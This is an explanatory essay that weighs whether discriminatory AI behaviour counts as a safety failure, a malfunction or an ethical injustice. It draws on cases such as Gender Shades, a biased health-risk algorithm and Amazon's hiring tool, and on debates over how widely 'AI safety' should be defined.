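# Is discriminatory AI behaviour a safety failure or an ethical problem?

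## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes treat people worse because of their race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected trait. Researchers have documented such treatment in hiring, medicine, policing and face recognition, and hardly anybody in the debate defends it. People disagree about what sort of problem it is. Some classify it as a safety failure, like a brake that does not engage or a chatbot that helps somebody make a weapon. Others classify it as an ethical problem, a wrong that some people do to others through a machine. Part of the dispute comes from real differences about facts and values, but much of it comes from people using "bias", "failure" and "safety" in different senses.

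In an invented case, a delivery company receives 400 applications to manage its depots, 200 from men and 200 from women, and all the applicants are equally qualified. The company ranks them with a screening tool that a supplier trained on ten years of the company's hiring records. The tool has no information about anybody's sex, but it lowers the score of anyone with a gap in employment, because the company's managers seldom hired such people. More of the women have gaps, mostly from years spent caring for children. The tool passes 100 of the men and 60 of the women to the interview stage.

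People can agree on every fact of this case and still classify it differently. An engineer will call it a malfunction if the company wanted a ranking by ability to run a depot, but if the company wanted a prediction of whom its managers would have picked, the tool may be working rather well. A safety regulator will probably say that the matter belongs to another office, since the tool has injured nobody and damaged nothing. A civil-rights lawyer will call the result possible unlawful discrimination and ask what a gap in employment has to do with running a depot. An ethicist will call it unfair to the women, whether or not a law forbids it.

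### Bias and discrimination

An AI system shows discriminatory behaviour when its outputs or decisions wrongly disadvantage people because of a protected trait, or in a pattern that tracks one. The definition includes patterns so that it can cover systems like the depot tool, which never receives an applicant's sex, and it requires the disadvantage to be wrongful because many unequal outcomes don't wrong anyone.

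Bias is a broader idea. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use the word in an older, neutral sense, for any deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, legal or moral, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the US figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population, so both are statistically biased. Whether either is morally biased depends on which moral standard is applied and on how the imbalance arose. Developers may also introduce one bias to avoid another. Danks and London imagine a tool for allocating health care whose developers deliberately skew the training data to reflect a fairer distribution than the existing one, so that the tool will not perpetuate the status quo.

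A charge of bias is therefore incomplete until the person making it names the standard, and bias alone does not amount to discrimination. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, give the example of an algorithm that favours young applicants. It discriminates against older people only if the setting does not justify hiring more of the young. A theatre casting teenage roles might have a justification, but a bank hiring cashiers probably would not. They complain that technical researchers often treat the two words as equivalent, or measure bias without asking whether anybody has suffered discrimination.

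*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes two cases that show why the disadvantage matters. In US census data, 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people, so alphabetical order can sort people by race without anybody intending it. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall for students at the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. The hall had the same light, paper and desks as the others, and nobody was disadvantaged. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Children at the end of the alphabet, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start.

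US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. If the supplier had given the depot tool each applicant's sex and subtracted points from the women, that would be disparate treatment. The tool as described applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule burdens women more, so it may be a case of disparate impact.

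Ferrer and colleagues describe two rough numerical tests used in US practice to spot such candidates. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate for the protected group below four-fifths of the other group's rate can serve as initial evidence of adverse impact. The depot tool selects 30% of the women and 50% of the men, a ratio of 0.6. The test under the Castaneda rule is whether the number selected from the protected group is more than three standard deviations below the number expected from random selection. Random selection of 160 people from this pool would yield about 80 women, and the tool's 60 is about 3.2 standard deviations below that on a simple binomial calculation. Neither test settles the case, because the company may still try to justify its rule.

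The harm to people also varies in kind. The depot tool denies women an opportunity. A health algorithm, one of the documented cases that Silva and Oduro (2026) collect in *Whose Safety?*, similarly referred too few Black patients for care. Other systems serve everybody but work less well for some groups. Stinson cites face-analysis software that was an order of magnitude less accurate at determining gender for Black women's faces than for white men's. A third kind of harm is demeaning portrayal, as when a system repeats stereotypes about a group. Silva and Oduro's example is covert racism in language models that depends on the dialect a person writes in. Demeaning portrayal is harder to count because it can do harm even where nobody loses a job or a loan. The terms for these harms are not settled. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report a well-known taxonomy that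 puts both biased representations and disparities between groups under the single heading of "representational harms".

### Specification, fault and harm

The engineer's hesitation over the depot tool comes from the difference between a purpose and a specification. A system's purpose is what it is for, and its specification is the written or implied statement of what it must and must not do. The specification may capture the purpose badly. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, calls the gap between human intentions and the specifications developers work from "under-specificity", and lists both it and opacity as features of AI that challenge existing safety practice.

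Computer scientists who study dependability have a settled vocabulary for describing failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, where correct service means doing what the system is for. A system can therefore fail by breaking its specification, or while meeting a specification that described its purpose inadequately. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of an error. Many faults lie dormant, causing no error, and many errors never cause a failure.

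"Malfunction" is the everyday word for such a failure, in which a system departs from what it is specified or meant to do. Suppose the company wanted good depot managers and the supplier wrote "predict past hiring decisions" as a convenient stand-in. The fault is the choice of old decisions as a measure of merit, the error is the weight the trained model puts on gaps in employment, and the failure is that the tool ranks equally good applicants with such gaps lower. The tool has malfunctioned even though it meets its specification, because it does not do what the company meant it to do.

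Suppose instead that the company wanted managers who had never taken time off, specified that, and got them. The tool then meets its specification and serves its purpose, so nothing has malfunctioned, but it treats the women as badly as before. One of the main disagreements between the views described below is whether a legitimate purpose must always include not discriminating.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. For the depot tool, the hazardous state is a set of scores that correlate with sex, and the worst-case condition in the environment is a recruiter who interviews only the people at the top of the list. If the recruiter ignores the list, the hazard still exists but doesn't lead to a loss for the women.

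The definition of harm or loss is less settled than the definition of a hazard. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, limits harm to damage to people's health, property or the environment. System-safety engineers often use a broader definition. One that the Eclipse Foundation reproduces from a standard handbook says a loss involves "something of value to stakeholders". Being denied a fair chance at a job is a loss under that definition, but it is not harm under the ISO/IEC one.

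### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Reliability means delivering correct service continuously. Safety concerns what happens to people and their surroundings, and engineers have long insisted that a system can have one without the other. In a column in *Communications of the ACM*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable whether it is fired into an empty desert or in a crowded mall, but is safe only in the desert. Her other example is a chemical plant that produces its chemicals without interruption but pollutes its surroundings.

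Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a less deadly case from Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When a ferry carrying the cars moved, the devices disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device worked as designed, but the designers had not considered that a ferry could move a parked car.

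Leveson holds that virtually all accidents involving software start this way, with unsafe requirements. In the hundreds of cases she has seen over 40 years, none came from faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. That is one expert's experience and not a statistical survey, but it is a lot of experience, and the lesson carries over to the depot tool: checking that the tool meets its specification cannot show that the specification was harmless. (The reverse also holds. A screening tool that crashes every Monday is unreliable and discriminates against nobody.)

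Leveson also argues that software cannot be unsafe by itself, since only physical things can injure people or damage property. A screening tool controls no physical process, so anyone who uses the distinction between reliability and safety to argue that discrimination is a safety matter needs a broader idea of harm than the one Leveson uses in that column.

### Three senses of "safety"

In the narrow sense, safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. This is the ISO/IEC sense, and Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, take it as the baseline from which newer uses of the word have spread. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Even this sense involves values, because ISO/IEC define a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society.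 It also covers some discrimination. The depot tool poses no safety problem in this sense, but a health algorithm that refers too few Black patients does, because it endangers their health.

In the wide sense, safety means preventing or reducing any harm that AI systems cause, including social harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a version of this definition for research, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Some official bodies also use the wide sense. Fearnley and Habli quote the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which listed "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" among the societal harms relevant to safety. The depot tool is clearly a safety matter in this sense.

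In the frontier sense, safety means preventing severe harm from "frontier" models, the most capable ones at a given time. Silva and Oduro observe that the leading developers' safety frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control over the AI. Most of these frameworks contain no threshold at which discriminatory harm would oblige the company to act. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which includes discriminatory outcomes. The depot tool would not count as a safety problem under most of the others.

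People who favour the narrow sense of "safety" and people who favour the frontier sense often join in opposing the wide one, though their own senses differ a good deal. Worries about a superintelligent system escaping control go beyond Fearnley and Habli's engineering baseline for "safety" as much as worries about injustice do.

### What "AI ethics" refers to

"AI ethics" has at least two meanings in this debate. One is a field of research, which Silva and Oduro describe as work on the harms AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, unaccountable decisions and unjustly distributed burdens. The field grew out of studies of systems already in use, and its best-known venue is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Much of the work is empirical, and a good part of it is measurement.

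The other meaning is a set of principles that organisations publish and promise to follow. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) contains a typical one, the "principle of discriminatory non-harm", which it presents as a minimum threshold of fairness. Under this principle, designers and users of AI systems should prioritise reducing bias and keeping discriminatory influences out of their models' outputs. Nobody is bound by such principles until a law, regulator or contract requires them. Critics who call "ethics" toothless usually mean these principles, not the research field.

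Neither meaning is entirely separate from safety. *From Principles to Practice* (2024), a survey of AI ethics and regulation, treats non-discrimination and safety as separate principles that interact, but it also includes avoiding unfair risks to particular groups under safety. The literature doesn't divide safety from ethics as clearly as the question implies.

### Three questions and four views

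The dispute mixes three questions that are better kept separate. The first is whether discriminatory behaviour is a malfunction, a harm, an injustice, or several of these. The second is which field of research or public body should deal with it, and the third is which legal rules should apply.

An answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. Someone may think that discrimination is entirely an injustice and still want safety engineers to look for it, because they are practised at tracing losses back to design decisions. Someone else may regard it as simply a malfunction and want an equality commission to police it, because a safety institute knows little about employers. A court hearing the case of the depot tool will apply employment law whatever the engineer calls the tool's behaviour. Stinson similarly distinguishes where bias occurs in a system from who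 is responsible for it. Finding that the training data are skewed, for example, does not establish that the people who gathered them were careless.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it matters which field deals with discrimination, because a discipline's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments consult as experts. This argument leaves open what discrimination is.

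Four views dominate the debate. On the malfunction view, a system that discriminates is not behaving as specified or intended, and engineers should prevent this as they prevent other faults. On the wide-safety view, any sensible definition of safety covers all the harm that AI systems cause, including discrimination. On the narrow-safety view, "safety" should stay reserved for injury and catastrophe, and discrimination should be dealt with under another name. On the injustice view, discrimination is a wrong that people and institutions commit, often with systems that work as their owners wish, and describing it as a fault hides the wrong.

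## The view that discrimination is a malfunction

The malfunction view starts from what a system is for. Set out in steps, the argument for it is:

1. An AI system has a purpose.
2. That purpose includes serving everyone in the system's intended population, and distinguishing between them only on grounds relevant to the task.
3. Discriminatory output departs from that purpose.
4. Output that departs from a system's purpose is a malfunction.
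5. So discriminatory output is a malfunction, and engineers should find and fix it as they would any other defect.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is hard to deny for some products. A company that sells a face-recognition lock to the public sells it to Black women too, and a lock that doesn't recognise them doesn't do what they paid for. The step is easier to contest for a hiring tool, because an employer may say that the tool's purpose is whatever the employer wanted from it. The advice to find and fix the defect also rests on the unstated assumption that engineers' usual methods work on defects of this kind.

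The view appeals to people who build systems because companies already employ staff to track down defects, and they can admit to a defect without admitting to prejudice. Staff can also file a bug report without first settling what justice requires. The view has some official standing too, since the first International AI Safety Report (2025) lists bias among the risks from malfunctions.

### From a mark of quality to a bug

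The idea is older than modern machine learning. In *Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) proposed judging computer systems by their freedom from bias as well as their reliability, accuracy and efficiency. They used "bias" to mean unfair discrimination, in which a system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. They traced it to prejudice that existed before the system, to technical limits and choices, and to mismatches that emerge once people use the system.

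Stinson objects that real cases don't fit neatly into those origins. Her example is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to the office that allocated road repairs. The app was supposed to make the allocation fairer, but wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so reported more bumps. The cause might be an existing inequality, a technical dependence on certain phones, or a wrong guess about users. Whichever it is, Street Bump is close to an ideal case for the malfunction view, because its purpose was fairness and it failed at that.

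Friedman and Nissenbaum's proposal is weaker than the argument above. A slow program is worse than a fast one, but it isn't broken, and the same could be true of a biased program.

In *Software Fairness*, Brun and Meliou (2018) went further and urged software engineers to look for "fairness bugs" as they look for other defects. One of their examples is from Google Translate. When sentences about a male nurse and a female doctor were translated into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and then back again, the nurse became female and the doctor male. Another is E-Verify, the US government system that employers use to check whether new staff are allowed to work. Its rejection rate was 30 times higher for naturalised citizens than for natural-born ones, and 50 times higher for legal nonimmigrants, because of errors in government databases. The word "bug" suits E-Verify very well, because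 the cause is ordinary and correcting the records would fix the problem.

Brun and Meliou mainly complain that engineers consider fairness too late. Discrimination can come from biased data, but also from vague requirements, poor design, coding errors and unexpected interactions between components, so better training methods cannot remove all of it. They want teams to write fairness into the requirements at the start and to check after every change that discrimination has not returned.

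They are also candid about how a fairness bug differs from an ordinary one. A single crash proves that a program can crash, but a single rejected loan applicant often proves nothing, because many fairness properties hold or fail only over a large number of decisions. The result can also depend on who applies. Some definitions of fairness conflict with each other, and on one dataset a constraint against sex discrimination made a model discriminate more by race. (Repairs that break something else are, admittedly, an old story in software.)

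The idea has since become conventional among software engineers. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 literature reviews from software engineering. All 45 define fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results, and 19 also treat it as a formal property of the system. In practice, teams still tend to put accuracy and performance first. Valença and de Souza Santos also complain that the usual measurements compare results between groups without addressing what caused the differences.

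### One framework for safety and fairness

Kush Varshney, an electrical engineer at IBM Research, came to a similar position from safety engineering. He applied a general definition of safety from that field to machine learning, first in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) and then at greater length with Homa Alemzadeh in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016). In the longer paper, they define safety as minimising both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes.

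An unwanted outcome is a harm only if the damage it does to people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected value of that damage, which someone can calculate if they know how likely each outcome is. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing those probabilities, for example because the training data contain hardly anybody like the person the system is assessing.

Standard machine learning deals with only part of this. Developers pick the model that makes the lowest average error on the training data, which reduces risk but does nothing about the uncertainty. The error measure is also abstract. It normally gives every mistake of the same type the same cost, whoever suffers from it. Varshney and Alemzadeh let the cost depend on the person's features as well, and they treat fairness as a kind of safety factor, like the extra thickness of a boiler wall. Their condition is that the risk of harm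 for a protected group should be at most some multiple of the risk for everybody else, such as 5/4:

risk of harm for the protected group ÷ risk of harm for the unprotected group ≤ 5/4

(The formula in their paper adds up harm over each group without dividing by the group's size. Varshney later described the condition as a ratio of conditional risks, which corrects for size, and that is presumably what they meant.)

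The depot tool described earlier rejects 70% of equally qualified women and 50% of equally qualified men. If every rejection does the same harm, the ratio of harm to women and men is 1.4 and the tool fails. Varshney and Alemzadeh derive their figure from the four-fifths rule, but the two tests are not equivalent. If an employer hires 10% of the women who apply and 20% of the men, the women's selection rate is half the men's, well short of the four-fifths the rule requires. But the rejection rates are 90% and 80%, a ratio of 1.125, which passes the safety-factor test. So an engineer who borrows the safety-factor idea still has to decide what to count as the harm.

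The framework also includes other safety methods. A developer can build in safety by using a model people can read and by removing features that do not cause the outcome. A readable version of the depot tool would show how much weight it gives to employment gaps, and somebody could then ask whether gaps make people worse at running depots. A system can "fail safe" by passing unusual cases to a human. Audits and warnings add a safeguard outside the model.

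In a talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Varshney asked whether safety and ethics are the same thing in machine learning, and ended by asking the audience for the answer. His framework partly supports a yes, because it describes both a robot surgeon's slip and an unfair refusal of parole in terms of harm, risk and uncertainty. But his threshold for counting something as a safety matter, which includes sentencing, medical diagnosis and loan approval, generally excludes products such as news recommendation and transcription, where mistakes usually affect only the quality of the service. Brun and Meliou's translation example would probably fall below this threshold, as would their example of video captions that are less accurate for women's voices.

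Varshney's account also does not depend on the claim that a discriminatory system departs from its purpose. A system can do exactly what its owner intended and still impose a high risk of harm on one group. The account therefore supports the advice in step 5 better than the diagnosis in steps 2 to 4. It explains how engineers could treat discrimination like other hazards, whether or not anything has malfunctioned.

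### Face analysis: a plain failure at the task

The diagnosis fits some real systems much better than others, and it fits face analysis best. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru compared the error rates for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men. The products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

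An average accuracy score can easily hide a gap of that size. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one of the older test sets. A product that mislabelled 34.7% of them and 0.8% of everybody else would score about 97.7% on that set. On Buolamwini and Gebru's set, where darker-skinned women made up 21.3%, the same product would score about 92%.

Every step of the malfunction argument looks sound here. The companies sold the products for use on faces in general, the products did the task badly for one group, and nobody had any use for the errors. The specification was incomplete, since the companies never documented whether "male" and "female" referred to gender identity or biological sex. But it was still clear enough that mislabelling a third of darker-skinned women was a failure.

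The companies then responded much as they would to any bug report. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% for IBM, 4.1% for Face++ and 1.5% for Microsoft. Two companies outside the original study, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group, which suggests that public embarrassment helped prompt the repairs.

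In 2022 Microsoft went further and announced that it would retire gender classification from its face service. It had already nearly eliminated the error, so it must have had some other objection to the feature. The malfunction view explains why Microsoft fixed the error but does little to explain why it then decided to withdraw the feature.

### The health algorithm: the wrong target

The health algorithm that referred too few Black patients is harder to classify, because by one standard it worked. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that hospitals and insurers use to select patients with complex needs for extra help. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the hospital's programme automatically identified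 patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and referred those above the 55th for further consideration.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at one academic hospital. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the programme had selected equally sick patients at equal rates, the proportion of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

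The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and its makers used cost as a stand-in for illness. It predicted cost well, and did so equally well for Black and white patients, according to a later study of the same problem. But Black patients had less access to care, and treatment that people can't get costs little by definition, as Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*. Hospitals and insurers therefore spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

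Dependability engineers would call this a failure in a system that meets its specification, because the specification described the system's purpose badly. An accuracy test could not reveal the failure because, as The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* explains, a measurement is biased only relative to what people take it to measure. The risk score measured future bills well but was biased as a measure of sickness, and the discrimination lay in that difference.

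The malfunction view fits the case well, but only because the programme was meant to help sick people. The same software would have been working correctly if an insurer had wanted it only to forecast its bills.

The repair was again an engineering one. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. More recently, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) described AEquity, a method that helps developers choose a fairer target before they build anything. The researchers tried it on total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and it could identify the least biased of the three using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. It remains uncertain how common the original problem is. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*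 notes that Obermeyer's team warned they had examined one algorithm at one medical centre.

Ordinary malfunctions can stay hidden in much the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses the Obermeyer study alongside the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later check on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed, because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge how a model performs across a population. Discrimination can go unnoticed for the same reason. A hospital that kept proper records of outcomes could look for both problems at once, which is a good practical argument for treating them together.

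### Amazon's hiring tool: no independent standard

The malfunction view is much harder to apply to Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which resembles the depot tool. Reuters reported in 2018 that an Amazon team had begun building the tool in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. It learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the models neutral to those terms, but they could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, and it said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

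It is not clear whether the penalty for the word "women's" was a malfunction, because that depends, as with the depot tool, on what the company wanted. If Amazon wanted the best engineers, the penalty was probably an error. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the risk scores with the patients' chronic conditions and show how inaccurate the scores were. Amazon's engineers could not make a similar check, because they had no separate record of who the best engineers would have been. Their only standard was the company's past hiring choices, which were also the training data.

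Reuters also reported that the tool often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, and that this was part of the reason it was scrapped. That would be a malfunction on any account. But a tool that ranked the men accurately and still marked down the women would not have had this fault, and it would have discriminated more effectively.

Later research on hiring has found cases that fit the malfunction view better. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) added names associated with different groups to real résumés and had language models match them to job descriptions. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the comparisons, and names associated with women in 11.1%. A name doesn't affect how well someone can do a job, so an employer who wanted good staff would have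 to call this an error, even without an independent record of the candidates' merit.

### Whether software can malfunction at all

Some philosophers have a more basic doubt, unrelated to discrimination. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software in the strict sense hardly malfunctions at all. A cracked windscreen wiper malfunctions because it wipes less well than one may justifiably expect of wipers of its type. Copies of a program all follow the same design, so no copy can do worse than the others unless the hardware fails. If a programmer means to write a multiplication but writes an addition, the programmer has made a design error, and every copy will carry out that design correctly by adding.

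Floridi and colleagues call the wiper's kind of problem "dysfunction". They contrast it with "misfunction", in which a thing does its job but also has an avoidable bad side effect. Their example is a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer. A type of product misfunctions if it typically has such an effect, if the effect gives people a reason not to use it, and if a comparable product could in principle do the same job without it. By this test, a squealing car misfunctions but a polluting petrol car does not, since burning petrol always pollutes. They add that this verdict on pollution may change as clean cars become widely available at a similar price.

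Floridi and colleagues also consider an objection that amounts to step 2 of the malfunction argument: a camera's function is to take pictures without hurting anyone, so an overheating camera fails at its function. They reply that this includes too much in the camera's function. The camera should also not give off smoke, make distracting noises or interfere with other appliances, and the list would never end. They prefer to call harmlessness a constraint on how the camera should do its job, not part of the job.

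If they are right, step 2 is false as stated, because the depot tool's function is to rank applicants, and avoiding discrimination is a constraint on how it does that. But defenders of the argument can repair it with a small change. They can drop the claim about purpose and say that discriminatory output is a misfunction because it is an avoidable bad effect.

The repaired argument has sensible implications for the three cases. The face-analysis products misfunctioned, as the companies showed by releasing much better versions within months. The health algorithm also misfunctioned, since its makers could have chosen a different target. It is unclear whether Amazon's tool did, because that depends on whether a comparable tool could have done the same job without the penalty. People who disagree about what the job was will also disagree about whether such a tool was possible.

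Floridi and colleagues would add that even these misfunctions result from errors in design or specification. De Haas and Houkes (2025) reject that conclusion in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, arguing that it rests on two false assumptions: that a program is a self-contained unit and that its engineers completely control what the machine does. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many people and processes are involved in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore get worse without a hardware failure or a design error.

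Their argument concerns software in general, but it seems even stronger for trained models. Nobody at Amazon wrote a rule about the word "women's". But somebody did choose ten years of résumés as the training material, which Floridi and colleagues could fairly call a design decision. The dispute affects who is to blame, but it barely weakens the malfunction view, since engineers have always counted design mistakes as faults and know how to look for them.

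### When the owner wants the discriminatory result

The hardest objection to the view concerns owners who want to discriminate. In the face-analysis and health cases, somebody wanted a decent result and did not get it. The Gradient's article mentions the literacy tests that southern US states once gave to people who wanted to vote. The tests were notoriously bad at measuring literacy, but the results matched fairly closely whom the officials wanted to vote. Had a state automated such a test, the program could have turned away Black voters exactly as its owners intended, and an engineer could have found no defect in its data, code or design.

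Defenders of the malfunction view can reasonably reply that the owner does not write the whole specification. Legislators write part of it, and public expectations add more. A block of flats without fire exits is not correct just because it matches the developer's order. Similarly, a hiring tool for US employers has to satisfy US employment law, even if the contract does not mention it. The reply also eases Floridi and colleagues' worry about endless lists, because a discrimination statute lists the traits and settings it covers.

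The Volkswagen emissions scandal supports the reply but also shows its limits. In 2015 US regulators accused the company of programming its diesel cars to turn their pollution controls fully on only during official tests. The software did what Volkswagen wanted, but the company still had to buy back or modify the cars, much as if they had been faulty, because it could not waive the legal limits. So a product can be defective by a standard that its maker rejects. Yet "malfunction" would be an odd word for what happened. Prosecutors charged Volkswagen with conspiring to defraud the United States, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty. An engineer who reported only that the emissions software had failed to meet a requirement would have left out the most important fact, which is that Volkswagen used it to deceive regulators on purpose.

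The reply also makes the diagnosis depend on the law of the time and place. In 1959 the US Supreme Court upheld literacy tests in principle, and it was 1965 before Congress suspended them in the states that had abused them. A defender of the malfunction view can say that the abuse was unlawful even before then, or can appeal to what the public expected. But many white voters in those states expected the tests to keep Black people from voting. The defender therefore has to say that some expectations count and others don't. Engineering gives her no way to choose between them, so she has to decide that the tests were unjust before she can call them defective.

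## The view that safety covers every harm, discrimination included

On the wide-safety view, a system that harms people is unsafe even if it works as intended. An automated literacy test that turned away Black voters exactly as officials wished would be hard to call defective, but this view would still count it as unsafe because it harmed those voters. Defenders of the view therefore don't have to work out what a system is for or whose expectations of it count.

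On this view, the depot tool's ranking was a safety failure because women lost interviews they would otherwise have had, regardless of what the company wanted from it.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists six ways AI harms people, and only one is a failure of the AI. People may also fail to oversee a system properly, or a working system may do harm because of the setting it operates in. The other three are intentional: harmful design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The automated literacy test would be harmful by design.

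### The Safety Conception and its rivals

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini have given the fullest defence of the wide view. They define AI safety as research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and call this definition the Safety Conception. It applies to research projects, not to AI systems, so it makes the study of discriminatory hiring tools part of AI safety but does not settle how much discrimination makes a particular tool unsafe.

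Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many safety researchers would probably accept the definition if they were shown it, but that people in the field often speak and act in ways that conflict with it. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is "particularly concerned with existential risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the term "Catastrophic Conception" for the narrower idea that AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.

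The other rival is the Engineering Conception, according to which work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. The reference to methods is essential, because saying only that AI safety and safety engineering both aim to reduce harm would restate the Safety Conception.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the three concepts by asking which would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They judge each concept by how well it explains why the central research programmes in AI safety belong to one field, and by how well it helps reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

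They argue that both rivals do badly on the first purpose because each leaves out central work. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Methods such as interpretability, which means finding out how a model computes its answers, are useful whether the harm is large or small. A language model also produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing such things, so a field that studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss the common cause. The Engineering Conception leaves out different work, such as philosophical research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

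They argue that a definition broader than theirs would not help either. It would include research that doesn't aim to reduce harm, and the work it covered would have no obvious feature in common.

### Three imagined research communities

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three communities of researchers. In the "Safe Scenario", the community ranks projects by how much harm from AI they are likely to prevent, and politicians choose which experts to consult by what they know about preventing it. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", the community and politicians consider only catastrophic harm from future systems. In the "Engineering Scenario", they consider all harm, but the projects must use recognisable engineering methods and the experts must be engineers.

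Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the second and third communities to prevent less harm because they turn away some projects for reasons unrelated to merit. They also object specifically to the Catastrophic Scenario, where researchers can justify experiments on present systems only by claiming that the lessons will carry over to future ones. If two papers described similar experiments, only the one by people who already worried about catastrophe would count as safety research. AI companies could also talk a lot about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

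The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the community in the Safe Scenario always picks the projects that prevent the most harm, so almost by definition it prevents more harm than one that sometimes can't. Adopting a definition can't create such a community. Real funders have limited time and favourite subjects, and they may judge projects better within a narrow field that they know well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that concepts affect harm only indirectly, through decisions about funding and expertise, but they don't show that fields make better decisions after widening their boundaries. Their complaint about the two similar papers is more persuasive, because it identifies a problem caused by the narrow label itself.

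They also consider the worry that catastrophic risk would get less attention in the Safe Scenario. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, the community will still put it first. If it doesn't, then a community that puts it first anyway is less safe. (They suspect that it doesn't.)

This reply works if the community ranks projects accurately, which the worried reader doubts. Researchers can study the victims and records of past discrimination, but a catastrophe that has never happened has neither, so even a fair-minded community could easily underrate the risk. It could also overrate the risk, since there is no record to correct an exaggerated forecast.

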